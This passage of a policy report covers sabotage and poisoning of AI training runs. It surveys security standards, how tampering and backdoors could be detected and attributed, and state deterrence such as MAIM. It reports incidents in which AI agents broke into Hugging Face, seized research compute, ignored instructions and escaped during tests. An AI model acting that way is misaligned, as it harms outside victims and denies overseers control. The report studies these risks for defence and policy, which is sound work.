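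*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more restrained. It draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in computer and hardware security, whom its summary doesn't name. It concludes that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced states, partly because a company pays the full price of its security but bears only part of the harm from a breach. The rest falls on the country and on other companies. Adding protection to a finished building also costs more than designing it in, so companies' decisions during the current building boom will be expensive to reverse.

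IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. It recommends creating one, along with public money for research, sharing of information about attacks, and less reliance on Chinese parts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published the first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the highest security level. The group working on it has more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

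In July 2026 Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, published an agenda for the whole field. They interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, and refined the results at a workshop. Participants scored possible projects for importance and for cost-effectiveness:

- A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about incidents.
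- An open collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, followed by standards for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to test it.

These rankings are opinions, and the paper names only some of the contributors. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits to AI companies and could profit if developers followed the advice. Gekker and colleagues disclose this commercial interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. Irregular also ran the test environment involved in Anthropic's accidental break-ins.

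The studies also share authors. Asher Brass-Gershovich worked on the IAPS report, the agenda and RAND's 2026 report, and Sella Nevo worked on the agenda and both RAND reports. Their agreement that developers aren't ready for attacks by states is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. The conclusion is still probably right, because Anthropic promises protection only against most attackers, and OpenAI's own agents got around its research controls without a state's help.

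### Protection against tampering

RAND gave companies a detailed guide to preventing theft, which maps the threats and defines levels of protection. Banerjee and Aarne point out that no equivalent exists for integrity. They think market pressure alone is unlikely to produce one, and recommend voluntary guidance from the US government's standards agency.

Some defences work against both theft and sabotage. A company that restricts access to its weights also restricts who can change them, and SL3 includes frequent checks that systems still match a trusted configuration. Others protect only against theft. SL4, for instance, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This makes theft harder because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and a thief has to get them all out, but sabotage doesn't require taking any data.

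Training data is harder to guard than weights because much of it comes from outside the company, which is one reason RAND concentrates on weights. Banerjee and Aarne add that tampering with data is harder to find afterwards than tampering with code. A security tool can flag changed code, but poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

Backups protect well against deletion, and RAND includes them even in SL1. They are much less useful against corruption that nobody has noticed. If a developer keeps its checkpoints for 30 days and discovers that someone altered its training code 45 days ago, every checkpoint it still has may contain the damage. If the problem is in the data, even an older checkpoint isn't enough, because training on the same data would bring the damage back. The developer also needs clean copies of its data and code, and records of which copies are clean.

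Strict protection against theft may slow a company's recovery from an attack that stops its machines. RAND advises companies to keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and at SL5 it puts security well ahead of availability. For example, staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

Developers have begun to pay more attention to preventing tampering. Google DeepMind's framework covers unauthorised changes to model weights as well as theft. Anthropic says its security should prevent sabotage and manipulation of its models. It wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and AI would search them for signs that someone had interfered with training.

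Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from the intended weights. As part of this work, it began digitally signing its internal model traffic so that its systems can detect changes, and this has caught one rare, harmless fault. The check protects a finished model while people use it, but wouldn't reveal that the weights were already corrupt when training ended.

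RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design that would protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights and algorithms, and that companies could build now with proven technology. But the design is for running finished models and relies on fixed software, whereas engineers change training code all the time.

So Banerjee and Aarne are still largely right. None of the ten most important projects in the July 2026 agenda is specifically about tampering with training data, and none of the ratings above measures protection against it. A developer that meets SL3 for theft is probably less well protected against sabotage through public data or outside suppliers.

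### The cost of strict security

Strict security can slow research, which is also what many saboteurs would want. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the lowest two security levels add little burden and the third adds noticeable constraints, while the top two would probably change how a company works. Staff might have to work in isolated facilities and accept limits on travel, remote work and communication. These estimates are for protecting research methods, which can leak in a short conversation. Protecting model weights should disrupt daily work less, because a company can keep them in one place.

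RAND's experts disagreed about how tightly to restrict access even to weights. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks that better tools, which let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, would ease the conflict considerably. Although Thiergart wants companies to be able to reach SL5, he thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would be too great a burden for AI companies.

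In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had also decided to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. Its update gives no figure for the lost productivity. The slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured is one of the few figures available, but it covers only protection against faulty arithmetic.

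Competition makes developers less willing to adopt stronger security. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for current models, but argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would be pressuring it to move quickly. Google DeepMind similarly says that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. In a separate report on the government's role, RAND describes competitive pressure as an obstacle to voluntary security commitments.

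That argument is stronger for theft than for sabotage. If criminals can steal an equally dangerous model from a careless company, the careful company's security does less to protect the public. But a company that prevents sabotage of its own training benefits whatever its rivals do.

How much security is worthwhile then depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that strict security slowed research by 10 per cent, or about five weeks a year, and that a successful attack would set it back six months. If the security stopped every attack, it would save more time than it took up once the chance of a successful attack without it passed 20 per cent a year. These figures are invented, and they leave out the value of preventing theft. Thiergart would probably put the loss from an attack much higher. She argues that once AI systems do most AI research, a developer might never recover its position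 after a delay of weeks or even days, though she admits that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be.

Weak security can also disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI stopped training some of its models after the July break-in. And a company doesn't have to put all its staff under the strictest rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the riskiest models that companies use internally, so that they can test stronger protection before extending it. To guard against sabotage, a developer could likewise apply the strictest rules to its largest training runs and leave small experiments under lighter ones.

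## How a developer could detect sabotage and identify its source

Large training runs fail by accident so often that a developer has little reason to suspect an attack when a run stops. To detect sabotage, the developer needs checks that rarely raise an alarm during a healthy run. It may also need help from other companies, including the one it suspects, to find out who was responsible.

### How often runs fail without an attacker

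*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Newer runs still fail often. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company trained on 6,144 chips in 21.9 days. The run had to recover 103 times, or about once every five hours, which is a higher rate per chip than Meta's. Training usually resumed within ten minutes, but the machines took most of an hour to get back to full speed. Training steps that counted towards the final model took up 77 per cent of the time. Of the other five days, the company spent 1.7 using the cluster for something else and lost the rest to crashes and repeated work.

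Larger training runs fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a Meta run on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes. If each recovery took ten minutes, the chips would do useful work only 44 per cent of the time. The paper's design raised this to 80 per cent by letting one group of machines drop out while the rest continue. This design would also limit the harm from a deliberate crash.

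A developer can learn very little from a single crash. Suppose that a run normally crashes eight times a day, roughly the rate for Llama 3, and that the developer sees a 1 per cent chance that a saboteur is causing one extra crash a day. With a saboteur there are nine crashes a day, so a crash at any given moment is 9/8 times as likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the developer multiplies the odds of sabotage by that ratio after seeing a crash. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 792, so the probability rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

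Evidence that rarely turns up in a healthy run is much more useful. Suppose investigators find a change to the training software that nobody admits making, and that they would find such a change in half of all sabotaged runs but in only one healthy run in a thousand. The change is then 500 times as likely to be found in a sabotaged run as in a healthy one, so finding it raises the probability of sabotage from the same 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. All of these figures except the crash rate are invented.

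Counting crashes over several weeks is of limited help in detecting sabotage because the normal crash rate varies. Reflection AI found that the rate depended more on the cluster than on the company's own software, and a batch of fixes late in the run raised the share of useful time from 73 to 92 per cent. If the rate were steady, one extra crash a day would be easier to notice, since it would have added 54 to the 419 that Meta recorded over 54 days.

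The symptoms of a training failure may not reveal its cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over three months, the company's monitoring system identified 38,236 failures with clear signs of their source and 5,948 without. An invalid number in the calculation, for example, can come from bad data, a programming mistake or a faulty chip. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines causing a silent fault.

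ByteDance's system therefore removes suspect machines quickly instead of looking for the exact cause first. That makes sense when nearly every fault is an accident, but it can leave the cause unexplained. Meta's engineers classified the 678 interruptions in a run on about 32,000 chips and left only seven unexplained. However, none of their 16 categories was for deliberate interference, so an attack that looked like a software bug would probably have been classified as one.

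A developer worried about sabotage could keep the logs from machines it removes and check them later for patterns. Faults that stay with one machine suggest a broken part, while faults that follow a particular program or one person's logins need another explanation. Reflection AI's engineers record every failure and fix in a shared logbook that later shifts can search, which would make these patterns easier to see.

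### Checks on data, code and computation

Most published checks are meant to catch accidents, but several would also catch tampering. For data, the main one is a record of where each piece came from. Reflection AI stores this information with its training text, and each checkpoint records how much of the data the run has used. If the company later learned that one source was poisoned, it could work out when the model first trained on that source and return to an earlier checkpoint.

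Keeping such records probably costs little, but they don't show whether a document is harmful, since a record can correctly list the address of a poisoned web page. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to combine these records with filters that look for poisoned text, and to keep logs that nobody can secretly rewrite. They consider work on all these measures significantly underdeveloped.

A developer can use digital signatures to check that the code each machine is running matches an approved copy. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a file's signature, and it stops matching if anyone changes the file. The same method works for checkpoints and finished models. Such a check might have ended the trouble at ByteDance sooner. According to Tian Keyu's former colleagues, an early fault there disappeared when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a component.

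Checking a signature takes a computer very little time, but staff have to approve every change, which takes longer. Reflection AI limits the number of changes by freezing its code before a run and using one prepared copy of the software for every restart, although it still added some fixes partway through. ByteDance changes its code far more often. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts that its engineers ordered themselves over three months, mainly to adjust code or data.

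A valid signature shows that somebody approved a file, but the file may still be faulty. Reflection AI therefore also tests important operations against a simple reference version and blocks updates to outside software if the results don't match.

Saved checkpoints let a developer undo damage and narrow down when it began. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance can save a checkpoint at every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9 per cent. Those copies are for quick restarts, so a developer that wants to look back several weeks also needs an archive. A full checkpoint of Reflection AI's model during pre-training took up 7.7 terabytes. Keeping one a day for 60 days would take 462 terabytes, which a company with the money for thousands of AI chips can afford.

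Engineers can also find the source of a fault by examining the weights. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case of silent corruption to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and then identified the machine that had been handling them. Investigations like this took them several hours to several days.

A developer can test whether its machines are calculating correctly by repeating part of the work. Meta's engineers run the same short training job several times, using the same data and settings that should make the results identical, and compare the checkpoints. A machine that produces a different checkpoint is suspect. The engineers have to turn off some features that speed up training, so the method suits testing better than the main run.

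Altenbernd and colleagues use a method that needs less computation and runs during training. Their software monitors for unusual statistics and repeats a step only when it finds them. In their experiments, this monitoring slowed each step by about 1 per cent or less. The protections that Xia and colleagues tested, which also recompute selected operations, slowed training more. Both methods check for arithmetic errors, but neither would find poisoned data or altered code, because the repeated calculation would use the same data and code and give the same answer.

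Proving to an outsider that a whole run was correct is still a research problem. The outsider could repeat the run, but that would cost about as much as the original. Different kinds of chips also round numbers slightly differently, and the differences build up until two untampered runs no longer match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) suggests having the company doing the training record extra information that lets an auditor remove the effect of rounding. A mathematical proof would avoid repeating the run, but in 2024 practical versions existed only for very simple models, such as linear regression.

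Developers also compare a run with the learning curve they expected. The model's prediction error should fall fairly smoothly, and smaller runs help developers estimate how fast. Reflection AI tests the final setup at a reduced scale before committing the whole cluster, and compares the error, speed and memory use with its estimates. During the run, its engineers get an alert if the error jumps far from its recent average, and two engineers are always on call.

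This takes fairly few resources, and it should reveal an attack that makes a model much worse or training much slower. It is a poor test for backdoors, because they left general ability intact in Hu and colleagues' models. Banerjee and Aarne say that methods for finding hidden behaviour in a finished model need much more work.

### The cost of finding out late

How much a developer loses depends largely on how quickly it detects the problem. Suppose something goes wrong on day 30 of a 90-day run. If the machines crash, everybody notices, and the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart, which was about an hour for Reflection AI.

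Now suppose that somebody corrupts the training on day 30 without stopping the machines, and the developer discovers this on day 70. If the corruption has affected every checkpoint since, the developer has to go back to day 30 and repeat 40 days of work. The run then finishes on day 130, or later if the investigation takes time. On 20,000 chips, those 40 days come to 19.2 million chip-hours. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $38 million, though the delay might matter more.

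Forty days is close to the worst case. The developer might decide that the damage is too small to matter, as it was for most of the faulty machines in the hardware experiments described earlier, or it might be able to repair the model with further training. But it might no longer have a clean checkpoint from day 30, or might not trust the one it has.

Regular checks can be worthwhile even if sabotage is unlikely. Suppose a thorough check stops training for two hours and always finds the corruption. Twelve weekly checks during a 90-day run would take one day in total. They would find corruption after three and a half days on average instead of 40, saving 36.5 days. The checks would save time on average if the chance of serious corruption were above about 3 per cent. In practice no check finds everything, so the threshold would be higher. The chance of corruption includes accidents, so a developer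 might reasonably run the checks even if it expected no attack.

Past sabotage gives little reason to expect quick discovery. Stuxnet went unnoticed for about three years, longer than any training run lasts.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations

A developer that finds tampering then has to work out who did it. Hugging Face and OpenAI managed this after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was investigating strange activity in its own systems and at first did not connect it to the break-in.

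Stolen credentials linked OpenAI's incident to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had been storing in an account at another online service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. It had also come across the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one when it received the reply about the credentials.

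Some of these clues could have misled an investigator who had only one. The storage account belonged to someone whose login details had leaked online, so its owner was also a victim. The agents had launched much of the attack from a program that an innocent customer was running on a cloud service. Even the server's name would not have been conclusive, because an outsider might have hijacked the server. Together, the three matches made another explanation unlikely.

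Neither company could have made all three matches alone. OpenAI didn't know which credentials Hugging Face had lost, and Hugging Face couldn't search OpenAI's network. But while fighting off the attack, Hugging Face was lucky enough to recover some of the agents' own logs from the machine they were using as a base, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. It used those logs to reconstruct most of what the agents had done.

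If OpenAI had ordered the attack, it would have been unlikely to contact Hugging Face about stolen credentials. Hugging Face would probably still have suspected OpenAI because of the server's name. But OpenAI could have denied everything and kept its records private, and Hugging Face might have needed a court or the police to find out more.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to go through the record of the attack in hours, a job it says would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A frontier developer could use its own model with the safety filters off, unless that model was suspected of involvement in the sabotage.

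### What AI agents add to the problem

Investigators who trace an attack by AI agents to a company's computers can't assume that somebody there, or somebody who hijacked the computers, meant to do it, as they usually can with an ordinary break-in. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

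He could be fairly confident because OpenAI had come forward and was cooperating. The best evidence of intent is the instructions people gave the agents and the agents' written reasoning, and the suspected company holds both. A company that had deliberately attacked a competitor could claim that its agents had gone astray during a test, and after the events of 2026 that excuse would be believable. Independent investigators can check such a claim, as METR and Redwood Research did for OpenAI, but only if the company lets them see the records.

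A developer could identify the model that carried out an attack without learning who was behind it. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. If the model is commercial, its maker may be able to identify the customer who used it, though the account might have been stolen. If it is open-weight, the maker has no record of who used it or what for. A developer that found a rival's model inside its training cluster would therefore have good reason to question the rival, but it couldn't assume the rival had sent it.

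Wrong guesses could be dangerous when the companies are in different countries. Schneier thinks the incident "would be an international crisis" if the agents had come from a Chinese company. He may be right, because even with the same damage, American officials would have had less access to the company's records and less reason to believe it was an accident. He also asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law, since a company can be responsible for an attack it didn't intend.

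### Sharing reports of incidents

Developers could connect related attacks more easily if they routinely told one another about them. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange warnings. Banks and electricity companies already have such centres.

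To be useful, a report must include details that other companies can search for in their own records, such as account names, server addresses and exact times. Hugging Face's public announcement didn't list any, and OpenAI read it without recognising its own agents. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server and circulated it privately, OpenAI could have recognised it at once and might have stopped its agents before they took over part of its research cloud on 19 July.

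Reports also have to reach the right people inside each company. At OpenAI, early sightings of the agents' message board did not reach them. The company is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a pause.

Companies have reasons not to report sabotage. A report might expose them to lawsuits, alarm their customers or reveal how they train their models to competitors who belong to the centre. A neutral body could limit what competitors learn by comparing reports privately and contacting only the companies whose records match. Legal protection for companies that report promptly would reduce the risk of lawsuits, though it shouldn't cover a company that ordered the attack.

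Developers would also benefit from sharing information about ordinary failures. Meta, ByteDance and Reflection AI have published enough for others to judge roughly what is normal, but they count failures differently, and many developers publish nothing. If developers reported failures in common categories, including one for suspected interference, a company could see whether its run was failing unusually often. It could also learn whether others had seen the same unexplained fault, which might point to a shared supplier.

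An American centre would leave out Chinese developers, even though they could be victims or suspects. The American and Chinese governments might at least agree on a way for a company in one country to ask a company in the other whether a particular server or account belongs to it. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled that question within a day, but they already did business with each other and neither suspected the other of intending harm.

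## Whether sabotage could be deterred

A rational attacker will not sabotage a rival's training if it expects to lose more than it gains. Companies have to worry about courts and regulators. States have much less to fear from the law, and some strategists want them to threaten sabotage openly, to stop rivals from building dangerously powerful AI.

### When an attack is a bad bet

Sabotage is unattractive when the chance of success times the gain is smaller than the chance of getting caught times the penalty, plus the cost of trying. In symbols:

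pG < qF + C

Here p is the chance of success, G is what success is worth to the attacker, q is the chance that somebody identifies the attacker, F is the penalty and C is the cost of trying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain $500 million if a competitor's model came out six months late. It thinks an attack would cost $20 million and have a 40 per cent chance of working, with a 10 per cent chance that the company is caught and loses $1 billion. The expected gain is $200 million, and the attack's cost plus the expected penalty is $120 million, so the company would expect to profit by $80 million.

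Deterrence by denial lowers p, the chance of success. In this example, if better security cut p below 24 per cent, the attack would no longer pay, even if the victim could never find out who did it. Deterrence by punishment raises q, the chance of getting caught, or F, the penalty. Either q would have to exceed 18 per cent or F would have to exceed $1.8 billion. Smaller improvements in both security and detection could also be enough. With a 30 per cent chance of success and a 14 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected gain is $150 million, which is less than the $160 million in expected penalty and costs.

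The formula treats a company as one person, but an executive who orders an attack risks prison for a gain that goes mostly to shareholders. Fear of prison might therefore stop the executive even when the attack would benefit the company. On the other hand, a fine may not deter a company that is about to fail and could never pay it. An AI agent that attacks without instruction may not consider penalties, and the law can deter only the people who build and run it.

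### What a company risks

In the United States, deliberately damaging a competitor's computers can be punished by up to ten years in prison. Civil damages are a weaker threat, judging by the Lonestar case, where the award was $5.4 million with interest. A saboteur with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught would expect to pay only $540,000 in damages. An AI developer could claim far more, though it would have the same difficulty proving its losses as Lonestar did.

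A victim also can't legally retaliate by the same means, because the US computer-crime statute has no exemption for a private company that breaks into its attacker's machines. Retaliation could hit an innocent party too. If Hugging Face had struck back at the source of the July attack, it would have hit the cloud customer whose program OpenAI's agents were using.

### Damage that nobody ordered

A saboteur could blame its AI agents for an attack. How much it would gain by doing so depends on how the law treats damage that nobody ordered, and the break-in at Hugging Face has led to a court case on that question.

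On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST accuses the company of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, in violation of California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

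The new law removes one defence but doesn't settle the case. LASST still alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can answer that it didn't recognise its agents' attack until a week after the attack ended. LASST could then point to the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. A competitor whose training had suffered would find it easier to show that it was harmed.

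California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a "public nuisance" for developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. The state is also seeking civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026), and Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

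Bonta's case is based on how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so he may not need to show that anyone there intended the attack. If he wins, blaming the agents will be a much less useful excuse for saboteurs and careless developers alike.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its requests in October because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

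The Commission is also looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For a hypothetical company with sales of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, close to the penalty in the example above. Unlike a competitor suing for damages, the Commission wouldn't have to prove how much a delay had cost the victim.

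But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, European law will be weakest in research tests, where OpenAI's models attacked far more often than under product conditions.

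Heavy penalties for accidents could discourage developers from disclosing them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents themselves, and lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators followed. If another developer kept quiet to avoid the same outcome, it would be harder to discover who was behind an attack, whether or not anyone had ordered it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Domestic law offers little protection against a foreign government. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence between states, MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is meant to deter a rival from trying to build superintelligence alone.

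"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that a government watching a rival try to gain dominance through AI would be in danger whatever happened. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone might suffer. If it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. The government would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start. The paper's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

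Their ladder of responses has five steps:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run. They put the theft of weights here as well.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, including large-scale attacks on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

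They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they doubt that a state could escape the threat by burying its data centres. Construction would take three to five times as long, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the sites would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this stand-off to stay stable on its own. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to unpredictable regimes, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect their projects, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. Governments would also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union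 agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

That last measure conflicts with almost everything a developer would do to protect itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to stop models from spreading to non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and sabotage it. On RAND's scale, that is roughly SL3. A developer that reached SL5 would weaken the stand-off by making itself harder to sabotage. The range of security levels that meets both requirements may also be shrinking, because AI models are giving small groups some of the hacking skill that only states used to have.

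The threat also makes sense only if superintelligence would bring overwhelming power. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) gives several reasons to doubt that it would: progress may come without a sudden jump, a rival could steal the model, and nuclear weapons might still deter an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that once AI does all the research, a lead of a few months could grow into a huge advantage.

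Nobody can settle that yet, but governments act on what they believe. A government that expects the loser of the race to lose its independence will put an enormous value on G in the formula above, and no ordinary penalty will outweigh it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning would allow complete domination, and argue that racing isn't in any country's interest. If governments came to agree, they would have less reason to race or to sabotage one another.

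### What rivals can see

A state can't disable a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. They would probably concentrate on chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. For example, DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 surprised senior officials in Washington.

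American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a powerful new design until it was too late. Arnold thinks fear of missing such a design could push each side to attack first. Spying might not calm either side, since agents who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Without an agreed escalation ladder, a frightened government might attack even sooner. They expect the threat of sabotage to lead governments to accept inspections, because each would want to see what the others were doing.

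This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM makes things worse, but it doesn't show that states would see enough for MAIM to work. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they think this could change. Even now, states that know where the chips are may not know what they are being used for, because a data centre training a new model could look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

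### Where to draw the line

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because each advance may look too small to justify an attack, even if together they change the balance of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as "reasonable" behaviour. Governments could make the red line clearer over time through regular talks.

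The comparison with infrastructure isn't very convincing. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, but few governments would have much reason to in peacetime, so deterrence may be only part of the explanation. A blackout is also sudden and obvious, whereas research could be automated gradually. If AI did 30 per cent of a developer's research one year, 60 per cent the next and 95 per cent the year after, it would be hard to say when the research became fully automated, and the developer would have every reason to deny that it had.

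There may also be little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis, another critic, that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections are of months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time, but it would also forbid more work that is useful and harmless, so fewer governments would accept it.

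### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is then attacked, so it might as well continue the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

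Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $200 billion and a government values success at $10 trillion. If the government would lose only the money it spent by failing, the project is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above 2 per cent. The threat of sabotage would then deter the government only if sabotage were almost certain to work, or if the government feared something worse than losing the project.

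Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might not be deterred. They argue that limited attacks would still show such a state how seriously others took the matter, and might steer it towards less risky methods. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja would find a delay useful because they hope MAIM will give governments some years to agree on something more stable.

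A simulation of missile strikes on American and Chinese AI computing roughly estimates how long such strikes might delay AI training. It combines forecasts of each country's compute with a model of how extra compute speeds up improvements in AI software. It then removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country could train an AI system of a given power. The simulation assumes that the United States partly cuts off China's supply of chips, which reduces China's share of the world's compute from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the strikes.

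| What the attacker destroys | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 per cent of current compute | Very little delay |
| The main chip factories | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the strikes come early |
| Both, in one campaign | A similar peak delay that remains possible for longer |
| Both, followed by 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Bombing data centres alone achieves little because countries are adding compute fast enough to soon replace what was destroyed. Destroying chip factories does more, but it comes too late once a country has installed most of the chips it needs. In every scenario, strikes in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. Overall, the estimated delay is roughly one to five years, and the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites.

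The results depend heavily on how the victim responds. If its government gave 90 per cent of the surviving compute to its leading company, that would almost cancel out the effect of a single campaign against data centres and chip factories. If only the chip factories were attacked, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

Other assumptions may make the simulated delays too short. In the simulation, the victim keeps building data centres on schedule, but private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that a foreign power has threatened to bomb. The simulation also relies on AI rapidly improving its own software. If software improves more slowly, chips matter more and destroying them should cause a longer delay. The simulation covers only the physical destruction of compute, not what hackers or insiders might achieve.

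These are also delays to a whole country, which a competitor that wanted only a six-month advantage wouldn't need to cause. One company could lose its lead over a domestic rival after a much smaller attack, since the government might give the company's surviving compute to somebody else.

### The danger of escalation

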